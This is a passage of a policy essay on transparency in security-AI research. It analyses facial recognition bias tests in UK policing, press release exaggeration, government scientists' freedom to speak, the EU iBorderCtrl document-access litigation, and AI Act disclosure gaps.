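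None of these figures shows how many wanted people the cameras missed. Researchers can measure that only if they know who walked past, so a University of Cambridge team sent 188 actors past police cameras in Essex. The system recognised about half of those on the watchlist, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The system was also more likely to recognise Black participants than others. A separate NPL study found no statistically significant bias. Essex Police (2026) published an explanation of both studies, including their disagreement, which is more useful to the public than reporting only the more favourable one.

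The Met has been less careful with its own claims about bias. It said its system showed no statistically significant bias at a setting of 0.6 or higher, but Biometric Update reported Pete Fussey's objection that the claim rested on only seven false matches. A test with so few errors can miss a large difference. Eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met called the sample very small. It is small, but even if 40% of the passers-by had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about 1% of the time. The make-up of the watchlist could explain part of the imbalance, so the Met should publish that too.

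### The police database search

The next dispute was about when the public learned of a test result. UK police also use face recognition after a crime, to compare a picture of an unknown person with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. This search uses different software from the street cameras. In December 2025 the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, published the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the search software.

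The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers and a collection of about 180,000 photographs. When a volunteer's photograph was in the collection, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then removed each volunteer's photograph, so that any match would be false, and counted how often the software returned a match. The false match rate depends on the threshold, which is how similar two faces must be to count as a match.

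| Group | Searches with a false match, threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Everyone | 2.7% | 32.6% |

At a setting of 0.9, the software made no false matches, but it found only 91.9% of the people who were in the collection, and 86.9% of the Black people in it. People whose custody photographs are in the database face the main risk, because a false match can make one of them a suspect.

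*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) describes the false match rate for Black women as almost 100 times the rate for white women. The arithmetic is correct, but the test included only 82 white women, with about ten searches each, so their 0.1% rate probably represents a single false match. One more would have roughly halved the ratio. Giving both rates, about 10 in 100 for Black women and about 1 in 1,000 for white women, is safer. The gap between white people and the other two groups, however, is far too large to be chance.

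The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) erred in the other direction. It gave the success rate, over 99% at the setting police use, but no error rate for any group. It said only that the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

The summary also indicated roughly which threshold police were using, which the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey. The laboratory's report gives success rates of 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85, 99.0% at 0.8 and 99.5% at 0.75. A rate of over 99% therefore points to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups are large, so the limited circumstances seem to have included ordinary use.

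#### Who knew, and when

*Police* (Jones, 2026), a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament, gives most of the dates. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) shows when the data protection regulator found out.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The laboratory gives the Home Office its initial findings |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias; they raise the threshold, then reverse the decision the following month |
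| October 2024 | Home Office ministers first hear of the bias |
| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report |
| October 2025 | It updates the report for publication |
| Late November 2025 | The data protection regulator hears of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes its summary |

The police chiefs reversed their decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. Some of the lost matches were presumably correct, so the police had a dilemma, but the public knew nothing about it.

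The regulator called it "disappointing" that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025), speaking for the elected officials who oversee police forces, complained that the affected communities had not been told either, and that the absence of any known harm was "more by luck than design". William Webster, the biometrics commissioner, said that oversight required the timely publication of research.

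The Home Office needed time to check the findings and buy a replacement. That might justify a delay of a few months, but not one of more than 20. Publication gave criminals little they could use, and defence lawyers needed to know about the bias while police were still running the searches. The Home Office relied on trained staff to catch false matches, the same safeguard that had let 14 wrong matches through in the London trials. POST links the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. When a member of Parliament asked how many people the bias might have affected, Jones gave no estimate but said the police inspectorate would investigate.

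### How press releases exaggerate

Scientists often blame journalists for exaggerated stories. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) investigated where the exaggeration begins by comparing 462 health press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories (*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*). They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

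| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the release did | News stories that had it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Exaggerated press releases did not clearly get more coverage. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated news. An exciting finding might lead both the press officer and the journalist to exaggerate.

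Rachel Adams and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first study, tested this in a randomised trial published in 2019. Nine press offices supplied 312 health releases. The researchers suggested changes to a random selection of them so that the headlines and main claims matched the strength of the evidence, then examined 2,257 news stories. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories about releases assigned suggested changes, compared with 52% for the others. The difference was small partly because press officers didn't always accept the changes. When the researchers compared releases by what they actually said, the figures were 60% and 32%, but that comparison is not fully random. The more accurate releases got as much coverage as the others, with 55% of each group making the news. In separate experiments with readers, Lewis Bott and colleagues found that caveats made people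 more cautious about a story without making it less interesting.

The percentages describe health research from British universities, so they don't carry over to security AI, but the mechanism probably does. Applying results from a simulated network to a real company is like applying results from mice to humans, and a press officer can hide the difference by deleting the word "simulated". A release is also harder to check when part of the evidence is secret. A health reporter can read the whole paper, but a reporter covering the baggage project can't look up the detailed detection rates.

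The studies also looked for overstated claims, so they would have missed a release that left out bad news, as the Home Office's summary did. A security-AI team should therefore check its release against the paper for both exaggeration and omissions. The Science Media Centre's *Bad media releases to blame for media's exaggerated reporting of health findings* reports that Ben Goldacre, a doctor who writes about bad science, proposed treating press releases as part of the scientific publication, with references and with authors accountable for exaggeration. Funders could adopt that rule at almost no cost.

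### Whether government-funded scientists may speak

University researchers with a public grant can usually talk to journalists about unrestricted results, because the university employs them. Government scientists have less freedom. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 2006 that the Constitution doesn't protect public employees from discipline for what they say as part of their official duties. They keep some protection when they speak as private citizens, and whistleblower law protects some disclosures about censored research. British civil servants, including staff of the AI Security Institute, generally need permission before they discuss official work in public.

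US federal scientists' freedom to speak to journalists and the public depends largely on their agency's scientific integrity policy, which is meant to protect research from political interference. White House guidance from 2010 told agencies that scientists may speak to the media about their official work after coordinating with their supervisor and press office, and that press officers may not tell scientists to change their findings. The Biden administration ordered stronger policies in January 2021.

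President Trump changed federal science policy on 23 May 2025 with the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which attributed falling trust in science partly to the government's own conduct. The White House promised open data, acknowledgement of uncertainty and acceptance of negative results in the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025). Agencies had to reconsider the integrity policies they had issued under Biden, and the order prevails over any older policy that conflicts with it, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. Until agencies issue new policies, the policies in effect on 19 January 2021 apply, according to another law firm, Bergeson & Campbell.

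The 2010 guidance had already shaped those policies by that date, so the order left scientists' permission to speak to the press in place but removed protections that agencies had added since. It also changed who enforces the rules. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* notes that a "senior appointee" in each agency now runs the process.

Supporters can point to the order's protection for employees who hold "alternative scientific opinions", reported by the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The order also asks agencies to state the assumptions behind a scientific model, which would improve many announcements about AI risk. Critics fear that political appointees will use the same standards to punish or suppress unwelcome results. Writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, Barbati-Dajches (2026) argues in *A Not So Happy Anniversary*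 that the order has weakened the policies that help scientists speak honestly about their work. Since a policy's wording can't settle how free scientists are in practice, agencies could help by publishing how many interview requests they receive, how many they refuse and why.

The order covers executive agencies, including the Commerce Department, which houses the US counterpart of the UK institute. GAO works for Congress, so the order doesn't apply to its test of chatbots.

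#### Central clearance

Under central clearance, one office approves everything staff tell the press. The best argument for it in security-AI research is that a scientist may not know what makes a detail dangerous. Someone who worked only on the artificial scans, for example, might not realise that a remark about them identifies the weak arrangement. A central office can also stop agencies from contradicting each other, as US agencies seemed to do during the encryption alarm of December 2026, and it saves junior staff from deciding alone.

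But the office usually answers to the people whom a bad result would embarrass. For the police database, the Home Office bought the software, commissioned the test and decided when to publish. Clearance is also slow, and if the people who know the facts can't speak in time, reporters will turn to people who are guessing.

Clearance is justified to protect restricted details, but not to change the tone or remove inconvenient findings. A workable rule would give the office five working days to name the passages it wants removed and give a written reason for each. The scientists would approve the final wording and could tell reporters that something was missing. For official tests of tools already in use, the evaluator should also have the right to publish everything except restricted details within 60 days of delivering its final report. Under the 60-day rule, the public would have learned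 about the bias in the police database by the end of June 2025.

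## Answering document requests and outside criticism

Journalists and campaigners in the EU have a legal right to ask for the documents behind a press release. The best-known attempt to use this right to get documents about security-AI research concerned iBorderCtrl, a project that tried to detect lies at the border.

### The lie detector

The EU gave iBorderCtrl €4.5 million over three years from September 2016. The project planned for travellers to answer questions from an animated border guard by webcam at home. Software would look for signs of lying in their faces and give the officer at the border a risk score.

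Researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University, one of the partners, reported an accuracy of about 76% in an early test and hoped to reach 85%. They had asked 32 volunteers to lie or tell the truth about the contents of a suitcase. With so few people, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 58% to 87%, and someone who lies because a researcher asked them to may behave differently from a smuggler. The university's scientists had also patented the technology and were selling it through a company, according to *iBorderCtrl*, a briefing by Patrick Breyer, the project's main critic. Nobody outside the university had published a scientific assessment of it.

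Even an accuracy of 76% would be of little use at a border, because few travellers lie about anything that matters. If 10 of 10,000 travellers were lying, the software would catch about eight of them and flag about 2,400 honest people, so only about one in 300 flagged travellers would be lying.

In 2019 a journalist for The Intercept tried the system at the border between Serbia and Hungary. She answered 16 questions truthfully, but the software judged four of her answers false. The officer told her that her score called for further checks, but he didn't carry them out. She saw her results only after making a request under data protection law. One person's session can't establish an error rate. In reply to questions from Breyer, the EU's home affairs commissioner admitted that the project had not evaluated how many people the software classified as possible liars, how often it was wrong,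 or whether it was wrong more often about some groups.

### The right to see EU documents

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents that the EU institutions hold, whoever wrote them. It also applies to the European Research Executive Agency (REA), which managed the iBorderCtrl grant. They can therefore request a deliverable that a consortium has sent to the agency. The regulation does not cover an email between two partners, but national law may give access to it if one of them is a public university.

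Applicants don't have to give a reason. An institution that refuses a request must explain how disclosure would harm an interest that the regulation protects, and the risk must be foreseeable and not just hypothetical. For some interests, the institution must also consider whether an overriding public interest requires disclosure.

| Protected interest | Can a public interest in disclosure override it? |
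|---|---|
| Public security, defence and international relations | No |
| Privacy | No |
| Commercial interests, including intellectual property | Yes |
| Legal advice, court proceedings, inspections and audits | Yes |
| An institution's own decision-making, if disclosure would seriously undermine it | Yes |

If an exception covers only part of a document, the institution must release the rest. An institution also needs the originator's consent to release a document classified CONFIDENTIAL or higher, or even to list it in its public register.

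The courts give agencies wide discretion to withhold information for security reasons. *Judgment of the General Court* (2019) concerned two campaigners who had asked Frontex, the EU border agency, which ships it had used in the Mediterranean in 2017. The EU General Court accepted that the answer could help smugglers locate the ships. Frontex then claimed nearly €24,000 in legal costs from the campaigners, and the court awarded it about €10,500.

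An agency has to account for everything it withholds. The rescue organisation Sea-Watch asked Frontex for documents about a July 2021 surveillance flight. Agence Europe's *EU General Court partially annuls decision by Frontex refusing request for access* reports that Frontex refused to release 73 documents, arguing that it would have to black out too much for partial release to be worthwhile. The General Court rejected most of Sea-Watch's arguments. But it annulled part of the refusal because Frontex had not mentioned certain photographs, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court partially annuls the Frontex decision refusing a request* (2024).

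An institution has 15 working days to answer and can extend this once by another 15. An applicant who is refused can ask for a review, and after that can go to court or complain free of charge to the European Ombudsman. Few people get that far. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)266* (2024) lists 7,274 requests to the Commission in 2023, 599 applications for review and 19 new court cases over access to its documents. The Ombudsman found maladministration in 13 of the 78 complaints against the Commission that she closed.

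### What Breyer asked for

Patrick Breyer, a German digital-rights activist who became a member of the European Parliament in 2019, requested the iBorderCtrl documents on 5 November 2018, while the project was still running. The EU General Court's *Sitzungsbericht* (2021), its report for the hearing, lists 15 project documents. One was already public. REA released three in part and refused the other 11, citing mainly the partners' commercial interests. It did not claim that publication would help anyone cross a border illegally.

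| Document | Why the agency withheld it | Breyer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics adviser's first report | It describes the project's own safeguards, which competitors could copy | A technology's ethical risks are not a trade secret |
| Report on profiling and stigma | It analyses false results and how the project deals with them | The public should see such an assessment before anyone uses the system |
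| Legal review | It reveals the partners' strategy for meeting legal requirements | A university probably wrote it, and the agency could black out real secrets |
| Study of border procedures | Collecting the information took the partners' know-how | How states control their borders is a public matter |
| Communication plan (released in part) | Competitors could approach the contacts it names | Promotional contacts with officials and legislators are not trade secrets, and the public paid for them |

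REA's argument about the safeguards is weak. If a competitor copied a good safeguard against false accusations, travellers would benefit, and the partners would lose little unless they planned to sell the safeguard itself. The agency also argued that publishing the ethics assessments could damage the partners' reputations. That may be true, but withholding assessments for that reason would protect the worst projects most.

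When REA described the technical documents to the court, it said that only border guards and project staff had taken part in the pilot tests. The Intercept's journalist, who was neither, had also had a session with the system. The agency may have regarded her session as a demonstration, but a public list of the tests would have shown whether it counted as one of them.

### What the courts decided

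The General Court ruled in case T-158/19 on 15 December 2021. The Court of Justice of the European Union explains the reasoning in its case-law digest.

REA had never answered the part of Breyer's request about the project's authorisation. It argued, in effect, that he had dropped this part. The court held that an agency must examine the whole request, and that an applicant's chance to apply again doesn't make up for the agency's failure to answer part of it.

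The court then considered REA's argument that the confidential markings in the grant agreement, together with the Horizon 2020 rules, created a presumption against release. It treated a marking as a sign that the content might be sensitive, but not as a sufficient reason to refuse. The agency still has to read each document and decide which parts the exception covers. The judgment concerned Horizon 2020, but the same reasoning should apply to a Horizon Europe deliverable marked SEN, because the duty of confidentiality there also gives way when the law requires disclosure.

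The court ruled that commercial interests did not justify withholding passages on general questions that would arise whatever the system's design, but did justify withholding assessments of iBorderCtrl's own legal and ethical implications, and the solutions its developers had considered.

Finally, Breyer had not shown an overriding public interest in disclosing the protected passages. The court accepted that the public has an interest in the results of research it pays for, but considered that the partners' duty to disseminate those results protected this interest.

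Before the court ruled, Breyer recovered the blacked-out text of the communication plan by technical means and put it online. The court still reviewed the redactions, but it denied him some of his costs and ordered him to pay the costs he had unreasonably caused the agency.

#### The appeal

Breyer appealed to the Court of Justice in case C-135/22 P. He no longer disputed that the exception for commercial interests covered the remaining passages, so he could win only by showing an overriding public interest. The court dismissed his appeal on 7 September 2023. It accepted that public funding can create a genuine interest in disclosure, but held that an interest this general doesn't automatically outweigh the reasons for secrecy.

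But the Court of Justice also found two errors in the General Court's judgment, as the law firm DeBandt's *Breyer Case* explains. First, the General Court had relied on the right of EU institutions and member states to see project results. That right gives officials confidential access, so it can't replace public access. Second, the General Court had dismissed concerns about fundamental rights because the grant obliged the partners to respect them. The Court of Justice replied that this obligation doesn't prove the partners complied, so it can't justify refusing to let people check. Neither error changed the outcome, because the General Court's other reasons were sufficient.

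The second correction may be the most useful part of the case, because an agency can no longer answer a question about discrimination by citing a clause that forbids it. Future applicants still have to show why disclosure is necessary, preferably with evidence of a specific danger, such as a test in which the tool misjudged one group more often than others.

| What Breyer won | What stayed closed |
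|---|---|
| A decision on the documents about the project's authorisation | The risks of false results from this system |
| General passages on the ethics, legality and reliability of such technology | How the project dealt with profiling and stigma |
| A ruling that a confidential marking is not enough | The legal requirements as they applied to this system |
| A ruling that the grant's rights clauses don't prove compliance | Technical designs and progress reports |

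After the first judgment, REA released many documents with large redactions. In *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, Patrick Breyer draws three principles from the case: only a project's tools and technologies can be trade secrets, results are not secret as such, and people can request documents while a project is running. The last two follow fairly clearly from the duty to examine each document. The first goes too far, because the courts also let REA withhold ethical and legal assessments of the tool.

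Breyer also says the released passages prove that everyone involved knew that using the lie detector would be illegal and unethical. A legal review is supposed to identify obstacles, so the fact that this one did doesn't prove bad faith. But it also matters what the partners did about those obstacles, and most of that information is in the passages that were withheld.

The division between general and specific information follows from the exception, but it serves the public badly. Travellers want to know how often this lie detector is wrong, and they can't learn that from general information about lie detectors, which anyone could compile from a law library.

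#### When the public interest did prevail

In March 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing four technical standards. Two non-profit organisations had asked for them and the Commission had refused (Euronews, 2024). According to *The European Telecommunication Standards Institute (ETSI)*, the court reasoned that such standards form part of EU law, so people must be able to read them to know their rights and obligations. This public interest outweighed the commercial interests of the body that had written the standards.

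Critics of a police AI project can't easily use that argument, because a research report isn't law. Chambers' *EU General Court technical vaccine data does not have to be disclosed* reports that the General Court again ruled for the company in a later case over technical data on a COVID-19 vaccine, and that an appeal is pending. Researchers should therefore not expect the courts to override a well-argued claim of commercial secrecy, and critics should not rely on the courts to get an ethics report in time.

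### Whether openness comes too late

The first judgment came more than two years after the iBorderCtrl grant ended, and the appeal ruling four years after. EU Reporter (2021) notes that the court relied on the partners' duty to publish scientific work about the project within four years. That deadline would have fallen in August 2023. By then the EU had been negotiating its AI Act, which covers lie detectors at borders, for more than two years.

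Civil society groups disagreed about how much the first judgment had achieved. In *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*, the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed the court's finding that there is a public interest in democratic oversight of surveillance technology. In *EU* (2021), the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 expressed disappointment that the court had not given public debate priority over commercial interests from the start of a project. Both are right about the judgment, because the court recognised the public interest but allowed it to be met later.

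According to Breyer, REA's lawyer responded to the criticism by telling the court that "democratic control of research funding is not necessary", because researching a technology is not yet using it. The agency also argued that companies would stop sharing candid information if they couldn't trust it to keep secrets, and that comments taken out of context could put the partners under pressure and endanger the project. The consortium responded that the lie detector was one part of a larger system, gave only a risk score, and left the decision to a border guard.

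An ethics adviser who expects every draft to appear online may write less frankly. That is a reason to protect drafts and private discussions, but not the final report.

The argument that debate can wait is much weaker, because the partners themselves did not plan to wait. In the passages of the communication plan that Breyer uncovered, they acknowledged that "a statutory legal basis will be required" before border forces could use the technology. To encourage such reforms, they planned to approach members of parliament, the Commission and border authorities. They may have been entitled to do so, but legislators who hear from a project's supporters during the research should also be able to hear from its critics during that time, and the critics need the documents to say anything useful.

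The consortium's point about the border guard is a safeguard only if guards often overrule the software, which the project could have measured.

Breyer wants the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency to assess the effects of a research topic before the Commission invites proposals, and he wants civil liberties groups to sit on the bodies that advise on security research. Both changes would start the debate early enough to affect the design. He also wants a legal ban on developing technology for more surveillance. That is a political choice about what to fund, and it wouldn't by itself make the remaining projects more open.

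### Counting public deliverables

A simple measure of openness is the share of a project's deliverables that anyone can read. Readers can at least begin to calculate this share from CORDIS for STARLIGHT, ALIGNER and popAI, the three policing projects described earlier.

| Project | Public deliverables listed | Total number of deliverables | Scientific publications listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARLIGHT | None shown in April 2026 | Not given | 57 entries, some repeated |
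| ALIGNER | 15 | Not given, but at least 17 | 2 |
| popAI | 21 | Not given | 7 |

Nobody can calculate the shares without the totals. The minimum for ALIGNER comes from gaps in its list. CORDIS lists the first update of the project's research roadmap and the "fourth and final" one, so there must have been a second and a third. These may well be public elsewhere, in which case the list is incomplete and the project didn't withhold them. The blank for STARLIGHT may also be a technical fault, and doesn't prove that the project published no deliverables.

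Even a better count would give a logo pack the same weight as an ethics assessment, and popAI's 21 deliverables on CORDIS include two communication plans and the results of a photo competition. A count also can't show how much of a public document the partners blacked out, or whether they had good reasons to withhold other documents. STARLIGHT probably had more to protect than the other two projects because it built tools.

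The count from the iBorderCtrl request is more informative because the agency had to list every document and its status. Before the lawsuit, the public could read one of the 15 documents in full and three in part. Breyer asked for only these 15, and the project may have produced others. The Commission could publish such a list for every project with little effort, since each grant agreement already lists the deliverables and their markings.

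### What the AI Act adds and leaves out

The EU's AI Act classifies polygraphs and similar tools for border authorities as high-risk. If a border force wanted to use a lie detector like iBorderCtrl's, the provider would have to document the detector's accuracy and manage its risks, and the border force would have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. Public bodies that protect those rights could ask to see the documentation.

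Most research falls outside these duties. The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Act would therefore cover a trial on actual travellers but not a laboratory test on volunteers. It also excludes systems used only for national security, defence or military purposes.

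The larger gap for outsiders is in the EU database of high-risk AI systems. Providers must register most of these systems publicly, but those for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and the responsible national authorities can read. Real-world tests of such systems go there too. Even the closed entries leave out the description of the system's data and logic, and the summary of the rights assessment. A journalist therefore can't use the database to discover that a border force is testing a lie detector, and a debate before deployment would have to start with that kind of discovery.

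Hiding some entries can be justified, since naming the exact tool a police unit uses against one gang could help the gang. But the closed section covers whole fields of government, regardless of the risk each entry poses. The EU could publish each system's general purpose and a summary of its rights assessment, and let authorities hide an entry only if they can say what harm publishing it would cause.

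| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, including most emotion recognition at work and in education, but not at borders |
| 2 August 2026 | A duty to tell people that a system is reading their emotions, with an exception for lawful crime detection |
| 2 December 2027 | The main rules for high-risk police and border systems, which EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone from August 2026 |
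| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already had in use |

Until the end of 2027, outsiders who want to know about a research project will still depend mainly on what its team chooses to publish and on document requests under Regulation 1049/2001.

### A practice for answering critics

A consortium can avoid most of a dispute like iBorderCtrl's by preparing for document requests before they arrive. The agency that receives a request normally consults the partners who wrote the document, and they may have only days to reply. Partners without a redacted version ready will be tempted to object to releasing any of the text.

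The partners should therefore write each ethics report in two parts from the beginning. The main part gives the risks, the error rates, the people most likely to suffer from errors, and the safeguards. An annex holds the details that would help an attacker or reveal a real trade secret. The partners can publish the main part as soon as it is final. To redact a passage, they need to delete the text from the file, because readers may be able to remove a black box drawn over it, as happened to REA.

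They can also keep a public list of everything they withhold. For the invented baggage-screening project, part of it might look like this:

| Withheld deliverable | Reason | Who outside the project has checked it | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scans with weapons | They could show how to pack a weapon so that the software misses it | Nobody yet; the partners are looking for a reviewer | 1 March, or sooner if the retrained model is ready |
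| Detection rates by type of object | They show what the prototype misses most often | National aviation authority | The same |
| Business plan | It contains prices and the names of possible customers | Nobody | One year after the project ends |

The CONFIDENTIAL report on scanners in use can appear on the list only if the Commission agrees. According to the first entry, no outsider has checked the scans. Disclosing this is better than leaving readers to assume that someone has.

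The list needs a calendar date for each review, because a review planned for "after retraining" would never take place if the manufacturer gave up on retraining the model. The partners should also publish the result of each review, even if the restriction stays.

Affected groups can do the most before the partners design the tests. For iBorderCtrl, disability organisations and refugee lawyers could have asked for separate error rates for people whose faces move differently or who are frightened of officials. For the baggage project, passengers with medical devices could ask how often the software flags them. The partners should pay these groups for their time, and publish what they asked for and what the project changed in response. Groups that take part must stay free to criticise the result, or their involvement will only help the partners deflect other critics.

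Suppose a passenger organisation claims that the baggage software flags people with insulin pumps twice as often as others, and requests "all documents on discrimination". The partners can reply within two weeks with the ethics assessment and the false-alarm report, which are already public. They also state how many test bags contained a pump and how many of those the software flagged, or admit that they didn't test this. Finally, they list each relevant document they are withholding, with the reason and the address for a formal request. If the organisation is right, the partners correct the public report and thank the organisation by name.
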